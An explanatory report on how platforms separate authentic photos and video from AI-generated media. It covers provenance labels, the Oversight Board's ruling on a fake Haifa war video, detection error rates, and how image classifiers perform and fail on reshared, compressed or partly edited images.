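# Telling authentic media from synthetic media at platform scale

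## What does it mean to ask whether an image is real?

Media authentication means establishing where an image, video or recording came from and whether anyone has altered it. Newspapers and courts have long authenticated single pictures, with time to call the photographer or consult a laboratory. Social media users upload millions of new images and videos a day, and some are now made by generative AI models, which produce photorealistic pictures and footage from a typed description. Lawmakers, journalists and users want the platforms to say which items came from a camera and which from a model.

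Someone who asks whether an image is real may want to know whether a camera recorded the scene, whether someone changed the picture afterwards, or whether the event in the caption took place. The answers can differ for the same image, and no single test is enough to answer all three questions.

### Four kinds of media

Authentic media is an image, video or recording that a device captured from a real scene and that nobody has materially altered, such as a hiker's unedited photograph of a waterfall. Edited media is a genuine capture that someone has partly changed, with or without AI. For example, Samsung advertises its phones' editing tool with a photograph of two dogs and two cats running in a field. The user selects two of the animals, and the tool generates a new scene without them.

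Synthetic media is generated entirely by an AI model. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page posted AI-generated footage of ruined, smoking buildings with the words "Live now – Haifa". The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews moderation decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ruled on the clip in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. Miscaptioned media is a genuine recording or photograph presented with a false account of what it shows, or when or where it was captured. If the same page had posted an old photograph of earthquake rubble and called it Haifa, a test for AI generation would have correctly found that the photograph was not synthetic, but viewers would still not have known that the caption was false.

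So knowing whether an image is synthetic does not establish whether the claim it supports is true. In the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, but the Oversight Board noted that an attack on the prison had taken place. Conversely, a genuine photograph of a receipt proves little about whether anyone made the purchase. In *SYNCRED-BENCH*, a collection of images for testing detection tools, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both problems but treat every synthetic image as untrustworthy evidence, whether or not what it shows is true. That simplification makes a test possible, but a platform that adopts it will sometimes act against accurate posts.

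The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, deliberately leaves the term "deepfake" out of its vocabulary for describing how media was made, because the word implies something about the maker's intent. European law does use the term, for AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

### A boundary of degree

Phone cameras blur the line between authentic and edited media, because most of them merge several exposures into one picture before the user sees anything. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, the phone analyses up to 150 frames for a group shot and, if none shows everybody at their best, blends frames into one that does. The people in the resulting photograph were all present, but they may never have looked that way at the same moment.

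The Pixel 10 Pro extends its zoom to 100 times magnification with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. According to Google, the phone's Pro Zoom feature takes several frames, and a generative model then redraws the far-off subject, adding "new, detail-rich pixels". PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) reports that on the latest phone the feature works on animals and objects but will not use AI to modify people. In a zoomed photo of a heron across a lake, the bird was there in that pose, but some of the detail in its feathers may have come from the model.

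The same difficulty arose in an earlier dispute over Samsung phones, which recognise the moon and use deep learning to enhance its detail. When critics accused Samsung of faking moon pictures, the company replied that the phone combines multiple shots, then improves detail and colour, and does not overlay an existing image on the user's own, according to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023). Both sides could accept that description and still disagree about whether the result was a photograph of the moon.

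IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a list of codes that publishers can attach to media, replaces the single line with a scale. It has separate codes for plain digital captures, multi-frame computational captures, media that an algorithm has sharpened or cleaned of noise, human edits with non-generative tools, edits with generative AI, and media created by generative AI. The code for multi-frame capture covers ordinary smartphone processing but excludes generative AI. Under that wording, the heron photo belongs closer to "edited using generative AI", although the photographer only zoomed in and pressed the shutter.

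Platforms have to choose the point on this scale at which a label applies. In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" and found that it was also labeling pictures with minor AI edits, which surprised their creators, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Some Photoshop tools triggered the label even when AI had left 99% or more of the picture untouched, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which is accurate for more images but gives viewers less information about each one.

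Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that the relevant question is whether AI materially changes the communicative status of the content, not merely whether someone used it. What counts as material depends on how the picture is used. Invented feather detail in a bird photo hardly matters in a holiday album, but it matters a good deal if a birdwatcher offers the photo as proof of a rare species.

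### Three kinds of evidence

A platform can estimate whether any upload is synthetic from the file alone, without the uploader's cooperation. One option is a classifier, also called a detector, which is a model that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic. Developers usually train it on both authentic and synthetic examples. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can attempt the same task if someone asks it whether a picture looks generated. Either model's estimate can be wrong about a real photograph as well as a generated one.

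Provenance signals record where a file came from and are either attached to the file or hidden in it. Content Credentials are signed metadata that describe how a file was made and edited, following an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA); the cryptographic signature protects the record against tampering. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is an imperceptible signal in the content itself that matching software can read. People can conclude little from a missing signal, because some generators attach none and users can easily strip metadata before posting. Labelling only synthetic items can mislead viewers into assuming that everything unlabelled is genuine, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, give this as Google's reason for attaching Content Credentials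 to every photograph from the Pixel 10's own camera app. They would sort media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, rather than into "AI" and "not AI".

Human judgment comes from viewers who report posts, platform moderators, fact-checkers and forensic specialists. They can use knowledge from outside the file, such as what a street looks like, whether other cameras caught the same explosion, or where a clip first appeared. In the Haifa case, several commenters wrote that the video was AI-generated. Fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse had already identified a very similar clip from TikTok as false and AI-generated, and the Oversight Board pointed to unrealistic white birds flying through the scene. None of this evidence helped until someone with the power to act looked at the post.

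### One post's path through a platform

The Haifa video shows how a platform applies this evidence in stages. A page with 161,000 followers that claimed to be a news source uploaded the video on 15 June 2025, two days into the war. Platforms often ask uploaders to declare their use of AI. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* describes labels that have relied on such declarations since 2024, and Meta's rules already required one for realistic video. The page made no declaration, and someone who passes off invented footage as live news has no reason to make one.

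The next step was the metadata check, in which Meta's systems read the signals that many AI tools leave in a file. If the signal shows that AI created the content, the post gets an "AI info" label. If AI only modified it, Meta puts the information in the post's menu. The Oversight Board found that this check covered only still images, so the video could not receive even the standard label automatically without a declaration from the uploader.

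A misinformation classifier, which looks for potentially false posts, not specifically synthetic ones, put the video in a queue for outside fact-checkers on the day it was uploaded. Six users also reported it, nine times in all, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. The fact-checkers never reached it either, because Meta flags more material than they can handle. The post drew more than 700,000 views.

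A post can leave this pipeline in four ways. The platform can take no action, which was the outcome here. It can add a label. Besides "AI info", Meta has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", which only its in-house policy teams can apply, for content that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. The platform can also reduce the post's reach, which at that time followed from a fact-checker's "false" rating but not from any of the AI labels. Finally, it can remove the post (a takedown), but under Meta's misinformation policy the post must be likely to contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, not just be synthetic or false.

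One of the users who had reported the video exhausted Meta's internal procedure and appealed to the Oversight Board, which took the case in November 2025. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) records the company's position that the 23-second clip broke no misinformation rule. Its policy teams then examined the video for the first time and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. The board ruled in March 2026 that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. By then the post was already gone. After the board asked about the people behind the page, Meta had disabled three administrators' accounts for offences such as misrepresenting their identity and engagement abuse, which also removed the page.

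On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio must carry a label (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). When Meta detects an undisclosed item, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can then declare the use of AI or request a review. Minimally edited images are exempt. A photographer whose genuine picture Meta mistakes for a generated one therefore loses audience before any review.

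### Counting the errors

A detection tool can fail by missing a synthetic image or by flagging an authentic one. The table gives invented results for a classifier on 1,000 images, 100 synthetic and 900 authentic.

| | Flagged as synthetic | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Authentic images | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of synthetic items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of authentic items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are synthetic, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Unlike the other two rates, precision changes with the proportion of synthetic images in the stream. The table has no row for edited media, so whoever builds such a test must first decide whether to count the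 heron as authentic or synthetic, or leave it out, and the error rates depend on that choice.

Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right, in this case 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%. A program that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same images and catch no synthetic ones. Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although they affect different people. The 20 missed synthetic images deceive viewers, while the 45 false alarms affect users who posted genuine pictures.

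The balance between false positives and missed synthetic images depends on the threshold, the score above which the platform flags an item or acts on it. Suppose the platform raises the threshold so that the classifier now flags 60 of the synthetic images and 9 of the authentic ones. The false positive rate falls from 5% to 1% and precision rises to 87%, but the number of missed synthetic images doubles from 20 to 40. Accuracy still rises to 95.1%, so anyone who saw only that figure would think the tool had simply improved.

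Researchers therefore often fix one error rate and report the other. For instance, Yang and colleagues cap the false positive rate at 5%, raise the threshold for any tool that exceeds the cap, and report the resulting true positive rate. Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a classifier scores a random synthetic item above a random authentic one, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. In the example there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and the AUC is the fraction in which the synthetic image has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no platform would use, two classifiers with the same AUC can differ widely in how many synthetic images they catch when only 1% of authentic ones may be flagged.

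## How does a classifier recognise a generated image?

Developers use three main designs for classifiers that recognise generated images. Some classifiers look for statistical traces that image generators leave among the pixels. Others add a small classifier to a general-purpose vision model. More recently, developers have retrained vision-language models to say directly whether an image is generated. Every design depends on labelled examples. If the authentic and synthetic examples differ in some way that has nothing to do with AI, a classifier can do well in tests by detecting that difference, so its error rate doesn't show what it responds to in the file.

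### Traces among the pixels

Many generators compose a picture at low resolution and then enlarge it. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) explains why the enlargement leaves a trace in pictures made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A typical GAN doubles the size of a picture by inserting a row of zeros after each row and a column of zeros after each column, then applying a filter that fills the gaps from neighbouring values.

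The trace is easiest to see with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. For a row of N values x(0), …, x(N−1), the coefficient of wave k is

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πi·kn/N), summed over n from 0 to N−1.

Inserting a zero after each value makes the row 2N long. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the first N new coefficients equal the old ones, X′(k) = X(k). In the next N, each term gains a factor of e^(−2πi·n), which is always 1, so X′(k + N) = X(k). The longer row's spectrum therefore contains a second copy of the original spectrum. The filter should remove this copy, but GANs often learn the filter's values during training, and the learned filter isn't guaranteed to remove it. Any remainder can appear as a faint checkerboard in the picture and as bright spots at regular positions in its spectrum.

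Zhang and colleagues built a classifier around this finding. It computes the spectrum of an image's red, green and blue channels, keeps only the strength of each wave, puts the values on a logarithmic scale and passes them to a standard image-recognition network. They trained it on real and generated pictures of horses and tested it on 14 kinds of image, including oranges and building facades. The classifier averaged 92.9% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for the same network trained on raw pixels.

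Later work confirmed that enlargement caused the traces. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) compared three versions of one GAN that differed only in how they enlarged images, and the traces weakened as the method became more elaborate. Classifiers can also find the traces without a Fourier transform. *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network* (2023) describes a classifier that uses the correlations enlargement creates between neighbouring pixels.

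Missing noise is another clue, because camera sensors add random noise to every photograph. Many current generators are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the image and use an autoencoder to convert between that version and pixels. The compressed version has little room for random noise, so the decoded picture is smoother than a photograph at the finest scale. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) passed genuine photographs through an autoencoder without generating anything, and a detector based on such traces flagged 91% of them as fake. The detector was responding to how software had processed the file. A genuine photo cleaned up by an app that uses a similar autoencoder might be flagged too.

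Traces also differ between types of generator. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested a classifier trained on GAN images against three newer generators. The classifier passed more than 99% of the authentic images but caught only 3% to 5% of the synthetic ones, because it had learned to recognise the GAN pattern and treated everything else as real. A platform using it would receive few complaints about false alarms, so it would have little warning that it was missing nearly all the images from these newer generators. Ordinary sharing makes the problem worse. *Beyond Artifacts* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated compression and editing shrink the differences in fine detail between real and synthetic images, which these classifiers rely on.

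### A small classifier on a frozen encoder

Ojha and colleagues proposed using a vision encoder that nobody had trained to detect fakes. An encoder converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise its content and appearance. They chose CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and kept it "frozen", meaning that they did not change it. They then trained only a single layer on top, which turns the features f into a score:

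score = σ(w · f + b)

Here, w holds one weight for each feature, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. With the usual threshold, the classifier flags any image that scores 0.5 or more. It has only a few hundred weights to adjust, which limits how closely it can fit the quirks of one generator. When trained on the same GAN images as the earlier classifier, this design was about 23 percentage points more accurate on images from unfamiliar types of generator.

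Researchers have offered different explanations for its success. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026), CLIP's features place real images in a compact cluster and most generated ones outside it. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that newer encoders do better because their web training data already contained many synthetic images. They compared two versions of the DINOv3 encoder, one trained on web images and the other on satellite images. Classifiers built on either version correctly identified more than 93% of the authentic images in a difficult test set, but the web version caught 89.5% of the synthetic ones and the satellite version only 12.1%. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the satellite encoder's training data also lacked ordinary photographs.

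Some encoders learn from captioned images to represent words and pictures in the same set of features, so researchers can measure how closely a picture matches the phrase "AI generated". In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the features of "AI generated" and "a real photo" as the classifier's starting weights, in place of random numbers. For one encoder, this raised average accuracy on images from social media and online communities from 81.4% to 98.5%. Using the two phrases alone, without any detection training, gave 91.6%. An encoder's knowledge of synthetic images can go out of date, however. Zhou and colleagues found that SigLIP 2, released in 2025, did not associate synthetic images with "AI generated", probably because its training images dated from 2022.

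Classifiers built on frozen encoders respond to different evidence from trace-based classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues tested genuine photographs that had only been passed through an autoencoder, the DINOv3 classifier flagged 3% of one set, while a detector designed around autoencoder traces flagged 95%. Which result is right depends on whether the platform wants to find invented scenes or any use of generative software. The DINOv3 classifier caught only 45% to 61% of photographs with a generated patch, probably because its features summarise the whole picture and the untouched area outweighs the patch.

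### A fine-tuned vision-language model

A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder converts the image into a few hundred vectors, and a connecting layer translates these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with a question, such as whether the post is AI-generated. Unlike the other designs, it can also use the caption and give reasons for its answer.

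General-purpose models have not been good at recognising generated images without further training. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven such models, including GPT-4o, and none exceeded 58% accuracy on a test set called FakeClue. Developers therefore fine-tune a model, or continue its training on examples of the task. After fine-tuning on FakeClue's training images, a small model from Meta reached 98.6%.

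Fine-tuning on narrow data can also reduce accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on images from one generator, its accuracy on a set of realistic images from online communities fell from 95.9% to 63.5%.

Training Meta's model to explain its verdicts slightly reduced its accuracy on FakeClue, to 97.1%, and the explanations are less informative than they look. In one example, the model judged a picture of a mosque to be AI-generated partly because the building showed no visible wear, but many well-kept mosques show none. The researchers reported an error rate below 5% for the model's reasoning on images, but they counted an explanation as correct if at least one of its reasons was valid. The most common fault was describing flaws that were not in the picture.

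### When the file format gives the answer away

A classifier learns whatever separates the real images from the generated ones in its training data. If it learns an irrelevant difference, it may succeed on test images that have the same difference and fail on others. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

GenImage, a widely used dataset, contains photographs from the ImageNet collection and a similar number of images from eight generators. The photographs are saved as JPEG, a format that discards some detail and leaves compression marks, while the synthetic images are saved as PNG, which discards nothing. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, suspected that classifiers trained on GenImage were partly detecting JPEG compression. When they compressed the synthetic test images, the classifiers started labelling many of them as real. That result alone did not confirm their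 suspicion, because compression might have destroyed the generators' own traces.

So they ran the test on genuine photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. One classifier classified 80.5% of the photographs as genuine when they were saved as PNGs. Light JPEG compression raised the figure to 94.8%, and heavy compression raised it to 100%, even though compression degrades the image.

A classifier can also use image size to recognise generated images in GenImage, because each generator produces square pictures of a fixed size, while the photographs vary. A classifier trained on 128-pixel images from one generator correctly labelled most photographs as real but did worse on very small ones. Grommelt and colleagues then retrained a standard network on images matched for compression and size. Its average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, although the matched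 set had less than a quarter as many images.

In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) deliberately created the same fault. They trained versions of one classifier on 800 photographs and 800 matching synthetic images, changing only which group they compressed. When they compressed the training photographs, the classifier treated compression as a sign of authenticity, and compressing synthetic test images lowered their scores by an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they compressed the synthetic training images instead, compressing genuine test photographs raised their scores by 0.62. Social media platforms routinely compress uploads, so the first classifier would miss fakes posted there and the second would flag genuine pictures. A standard robustness test, which compresses all the test images equally and measures accuracy, gave similar results for both.

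Researchers now often compress GenImage's synthetic files to match its photographs before testing, as Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) did in *Where Detectors Fail*. Other collections still have this mismatch. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the real images share one set of JPEG settings and all the synthetic images share another. A program could sort them perfectly by reading the start of each file, without analysing the picture. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on that set, and the researchers could not tell how much of that score came from signs of generation.

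Another remedy is to make each synthetic training image from a real one, for example by passing a photograph through an autoencoder, so that both have the same subject, size and format. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) notes that this suppresses several shortcuts, but that using a single reconstruction method limits the range of traces a classifier can learn. The classifier can also learn to detect traces of the autoencoder itself, and then score a genuine photograph as fake because it has been lightly processed.

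### Which photographs represent "real"

The choice of authentic photographs for training can matter at least as much as coverage of the newest generators, which tends to get more attention. In *SSAFE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same simple classifier, on the same frozen encoder, with four different sets of images. They tested each version on RealWorldBench, their collection of recent smartphone photographs, images from photo-sharing sites and output from 28 generators.

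| Training set | Images | Generators | Authentic photos passed | Synthetic images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 2 | 65.6% | 78.4% |
| OpenFake (sample) | 50,000 | 35 | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Universal | 50,000 | 28 | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Curated | 10,000 | 8 | 98.3% | 94.4% |

The version trained on OpenFake covered the most generators and detected nearly 95% of the synthetic images, but it wrongly flagged 70.3% of the authentic photographs. This problem did not appear on OpenFake's own test, where versions trained on between 5,000 and 100,000 OpenFake images passed at least 99.2% of the authentic photographs. The threshold of 0.5 may have been part of the problem. The AUC on RealWorldBench was 0.875, so the classifier still ranked most synthetic images above most authentic ones, and a higher threshold would have flagged fewer authentic photographs. But a platform needs a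 reliably labelled sample of its own users' pictures to choose that threshold.

Lee and colleagues built the "universal" set to try to fix a similar failure. An earlier version of the classifier, trained on a collection whose photographs came from older research datasets, had caught 99.5% of the synthetic images in a social media test but correctly identified only 41.8% of the real ones. For the universal set, they kept the same synthetic images and added 5,000 modern, high-quality photographs. They then made the "curated" set by grouping generators with similar features and keeping representatives of each group, which preserved most of the benefit with a fifth of the images.

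The 98.3% figure probably somewhat overstates the classifier's performance. Some of the added training photographs and some of the test photographs came from the same photo-sharing sites, Pexels and Pixabay. A blurred picture of a birthday party, sent through two messaging apps before someone posts it, may be quite different from those photographs.

### Meta's classifier in production

For its model IFM-AIGCSpotter-3B, Meta addressed the shortage of current examples by collecting them from posts on its own platform. The model combines an encoder with 300 million parameters (adjustable values) and a language model with 3 billion, and it is small enough to run on millions of posts a day. It takes in the image, the post's text and any words visible in the image. For a video, it also takes in the transcript, but by default it examines only one frame.

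Meta first trained the model on tens of millions of captioned images from the stock-photo company Shutterstock and from social media, then used 130,000 images to teach it tasks such as generating keywords and hashtags. The last stage used 200,000 social media images labelled as AI-generated or not. No one checked each image's origin. The pipeline labelled a post as AI-generated if its text or comments contained a term such as "Midjourney" or "AI art", or if the model from the previous stage predicted an AI-related keyword or hashtag. It labelled the rest as not AI-generated. The researchers then grouped similar images and kept the top groups after human confirmation, which left 30,000 positive examples and 170,000 negative ones. Meta continuously collects new images and retrains the model, so it can adapt to new generators, but only after their images have begun to circulate.

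These labels are least reliable for deceptive posts. The fake Haifa footage would probably have counted as AI-generated because several commenters said it was. A more convincing fake that nobody questioned could enter the training data as a negative example, and a genuine photograph could enter as a positive one if a commenter wrote that it looked "AI-generated". The pipeline also uses an earlier model's predictions, so that model's mistakes can pass into the next round of training.

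The post's text had helped to produce the labels, so a model could take another shortcut and score well by applying the keyword rule without examining the picture. Yang, Yan and colleagues therefore removed 90% of the text at random during training. Without that step, precision was 0.956 but recall was only 0.500.

The finished model had an overall precision of 0.886 and a recall of 0.853. It did best on Threads, with a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.919, and had its lowest recall, 0.818, on Facebook. The same pipeline labelled the training and test posts, so the overall precision means that the pipeline had also labelled 88.6% of the flagged posts as AI-generated. Precision would change with the share of AI-generated posts in the stream. The model was 86.0% accurate on Chameleon, a public set of realistic images with separate labels.

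In production, Meta runs the model on every post with more than 500 views and pools the results by account to find those that post AI-generated content excessively. Pooling reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but it offers less protection to a photographer whose polished style the model misclassifies every time. Meta exempts accounts with high engagement and demotes the rest, so their posts reach fewer people, but only in the feeds of new users and "marginal" users, presumably people who seldom open the app. Demotion gives viewers no notice that a post may be synthetic, and the exemption protects popular accounts however much synthetic media they post.

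Meta compared users who had the system with users who did not. After six weeks, views among marginal users were 0.21% higher and sessions among young adults 0.22% higher. Yang, Yan and colleagues present these gains as evidence of a better user experience. But views and sessions are measures of engagement, and they could have risen even if the demoted accounts were posting dull authentic photographs rather than synthetic media.

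## How accurate are classifiers on images from real platforms?

Meta checked its production classifier mostly against its own labels. Other researchers have tested dozens of classifiers on public collections and usually found accuracies far below the 95% or more that developers report on their own datasets. Many of these classifiers miss most synthetic images from social media. False positive rates vary more, from under 1% of authentic images for some classifiers to more than half for others.

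### Using published classifiers unchanged

A newsroom or small platform that wants a classifier will often download one and run it unmodified. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 published methods this way, in 23 versions, with every threshold fixed at 0.5. The test images were samples from 12 datasets that together hold about 2.6 million images from 291 generators. Average accuracy across the datasets ranged from 37.5% for CNNSpot, a 2020 design, to 75.0% for Community-Forensics.

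Guessing would give 50% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of authentic and synthetic images. Ren and colleagues describe their samples as balanced, but several classifiers scored between 0% and 3% on some datasets, which is hard to explain unless nearly all the images there were synthetic. In that case, the averages mainly reflect missed fakes, and a classifier that flagged every image would have done well on those datasets. The comparison doesn't include the separate false positive rates that would settle this.

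The order of the classifiers also changed from one dataset to the next. The rank correlation between two datasets is 1 when the classifiers rank in the same order on both and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across pairs of datasets, it ranged from about 0 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. SAFE, a classifier that looks for fine pixel traces (distinct from Lee and colleagues' SSAFE), scored 99.8% on one dataset and 3.2% on another. A platform that picked its classifier from a single published test could easily pick one that fails on its own uploads.

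Unfamiliar generators explain much of this. On average, the classifiers recognised 87% of images from ProGAN, an early GAN, and 73% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For three commercial generators, the averages were only 24% (Midjourney v7), 19% (Imagen 4) and 18% (Firefly v4).

*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test collection called AIGIBench and reports errors on synthetic and authentic images separately. The researchers trained 11 classifiers on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested them on 25 sets of images. SAFE had the highest overall accuracy. It detected 63.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the authentic ones.

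One of the 25 sets contained synthetic images from X, Facebook and Reddit, which the researchers found through hashtags such as #aiart and #fakephoto. SAFE caught 16.4% of these, and nine of the 11 classifiers caught fewer than a quarter. Ojha and colleagues' frozen-encoder design caught the most, 55.5%, but it also flagged 46.7% of the authentic images as synthetic, so it did little better than guessing.

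Both error rates on that set need careful interpretation. The authentic images came from research collections of portraits and everyday objects, so SAFE's false positive rate of 0.4% may not hold for ordinary users' photographs. People who tag a picture #aiart are usually not trying to deceive anyone, so their pictures may be more stylised than a fake news photograph. The classifiers had also trained only on images of cars, cats, chairs and horses.

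### Resharing, resizing and re-photographing

A platform may compress and shrink an image again each time someone shares it. When Li, Yan and colleagues compressed their test images to a JPEG quality of 50, eight of the 11 classifiers caught fewer than 2% of the synthetic ones. SAFE labelled every compressed image as authentic, so its true positive rate fell from 63.0% to zero and its false positive rate also fell to zero. Compression may have erased traces of synthesis or triggered the JPEG shortcut that Grommelt and colleagues found, but a platform would miss the fakes in either case.

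Resizing can do similar damage. Halving the size of the images and enlarging them again reduced SAFE's true positive rate to 16.2%. The operator's own software may cause the problem, because many classifiers accept only a fixed image size and the software must shrink or crop each upload to fit. SAFE flagged 36.7% of authentic images when they were shrunk and 3.2% when they were cropped, while its true positive rate was nearly the same (66.5% and 63.0%). Two platforms could therefore run the same model and get false positive rates that differ by a factor of 11.

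Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, built RRDataset, a collection of 10,000 authentic and 10,000 synthetic images. Many show wars, disasters, political events and other subjects where a fake could do harm. They shared each image two to six times on real services such as WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X, instead of simulating this process. They also made "re-digitised" copies by scanning or photographing a printout, or photographing the image on a screen or projected on a wall.

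They tested 17 classifiers, nearly all of which they had fine-tuned on part of RRDataset, and 10 general-purpose vision-language models with no extra training. Each pair in the table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Model | Original | Reshared | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 94% / 4% | 93% / 5% | 64% / 4% |
| DIRE | 90% / 2% | 90% / 2% | 1% / 1% |
| AIDE | 79% / 21% | 75% / 21% | 76% / 17% |
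| SAFE | 98% / 12% | 1% / 1% | 2% / 1% |
| GPT-4o | 96% / 7% | 79% / 10% | 69% / 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% / 5% | 71% / 4% | 62% / 15% |

SAFE caught the most synthetic images among the originals but almost none after resharing. Resharing hardly affected DRCT and DIRE, which both use a diffusion model to reconstruct images. DRCT had the best overall accuracy, 89.6%, but DIRE failed almost completely on images that had been photographed or scanned. AIDE, which combines pixel traces with CLIP features, was the most consistent, though it wrongly flagged about a fifth of authentic images in every condition.

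The vision-language models made errors on both synthetic and authentic images. After re-digitisation, GPT-4o missed 31% of the synthetic images and flagged 23% of the authentic ones as AI-generated. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly one in four authentic photographs that people had photographed from a newspaper page and posted.

A screenshot saves the picture as a new file at the screen's resolution, so it combines resizing with recompression and often cropping. RRDataset does not report screenshots separately, but its results for reshared images suggest how classifiers that depend on fine detail would perform on screenshots.

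In *REALIS* (September 2026), Gushchin, Abud and colleagues test classifiers on more heavily processed images. They collected 1.43 million images, including output from 42 generators. They made each synthetic image from a written description of a real one, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising subjects that people like to generate. For the hardest part, REALIS-Expert, they kept images whose content and quality gave little clue to their origin, then put each one through one to five of 35 operations, including blur, noise, colour changes and repeated compression.

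Processing reduced the average AUC from 0.87 to 0.65 for classifiers retrained on REALIS, from 0.72 to 0.54 for off-the-shelf classifiers, and from 0.73 to 0.59 for vision-language models. These averages cover only the stronger tools in each group, so typical performance would be lower. The best result on processed images was 0.75, from a retrained version of Ojha and colleagues' frozen-encoder classifier. DMID, another retrained classifier, had the highest AUC on unprocessed images, 0.92, but fell to 0.63 on processed ones.

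REALIS processes images more harshly than an ordinary upload does. Nearly half of the operations used one of the two strongest settings out of five, and most images were also shrunk afterwards. But mild processing accounts for much of the loss in performance. In a smaller experiment with vision-language models, the average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.71 at the weakest setting and to about 0.68 at the strongest.

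JPEG compression mainly made conventional classifiers miss more synthetic images. Vision-language models missed fewer synthetic images after every type of distortion, but they flagged more authentic ones. A platform that replaced a conventional classifier with a vision-language model would therefore be more likely to wrongly flag users' genuine photographs if they were blurry or had been shared many times.

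### Partial edits

In *MIRAGE*, Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a test that includes several kinds of image edit, using 64 automated pipelines that combined image generators with other tools. The researchers work for Alibaba's shopping platforms, and some of the edits are common in online retail, such as changing a background or showing clothes on a generated model.

MIRAGE-R1, a vision-language model trained to detect synthetic images, was 88.8% accurate on a set whose synthetic images were generated entirely from text prompts. Accuracy fell to 71.1% for images with changed backgrounds, 55.6% for photographs that an AI tool had edited from written instructions, and 44.0% for pictures that a generator had partly filled in or extended beyond their borders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training, was 50.6% accurate on that last set.

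Classifiers had mixed results on face swaps. MIRAGE-R1 was 77.1% accurate on them, but the classifiers in AIGIBench had seen no face swaps in training and nearly always missed them. For one swapping method, the best of the 11 classifiers caught 27.3% of the swaps and four caught none. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) used a test set with more than 500,000 deepfake images, and fewer than half of the detectors reached an AUC above 0.60.

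Meta's labelling rule exempts minimally edited images, but a small edit can be important. A swapped face may cover only 5% of a picture but change who appears to have attended a meeting.

### Commercial detectors, video and audio

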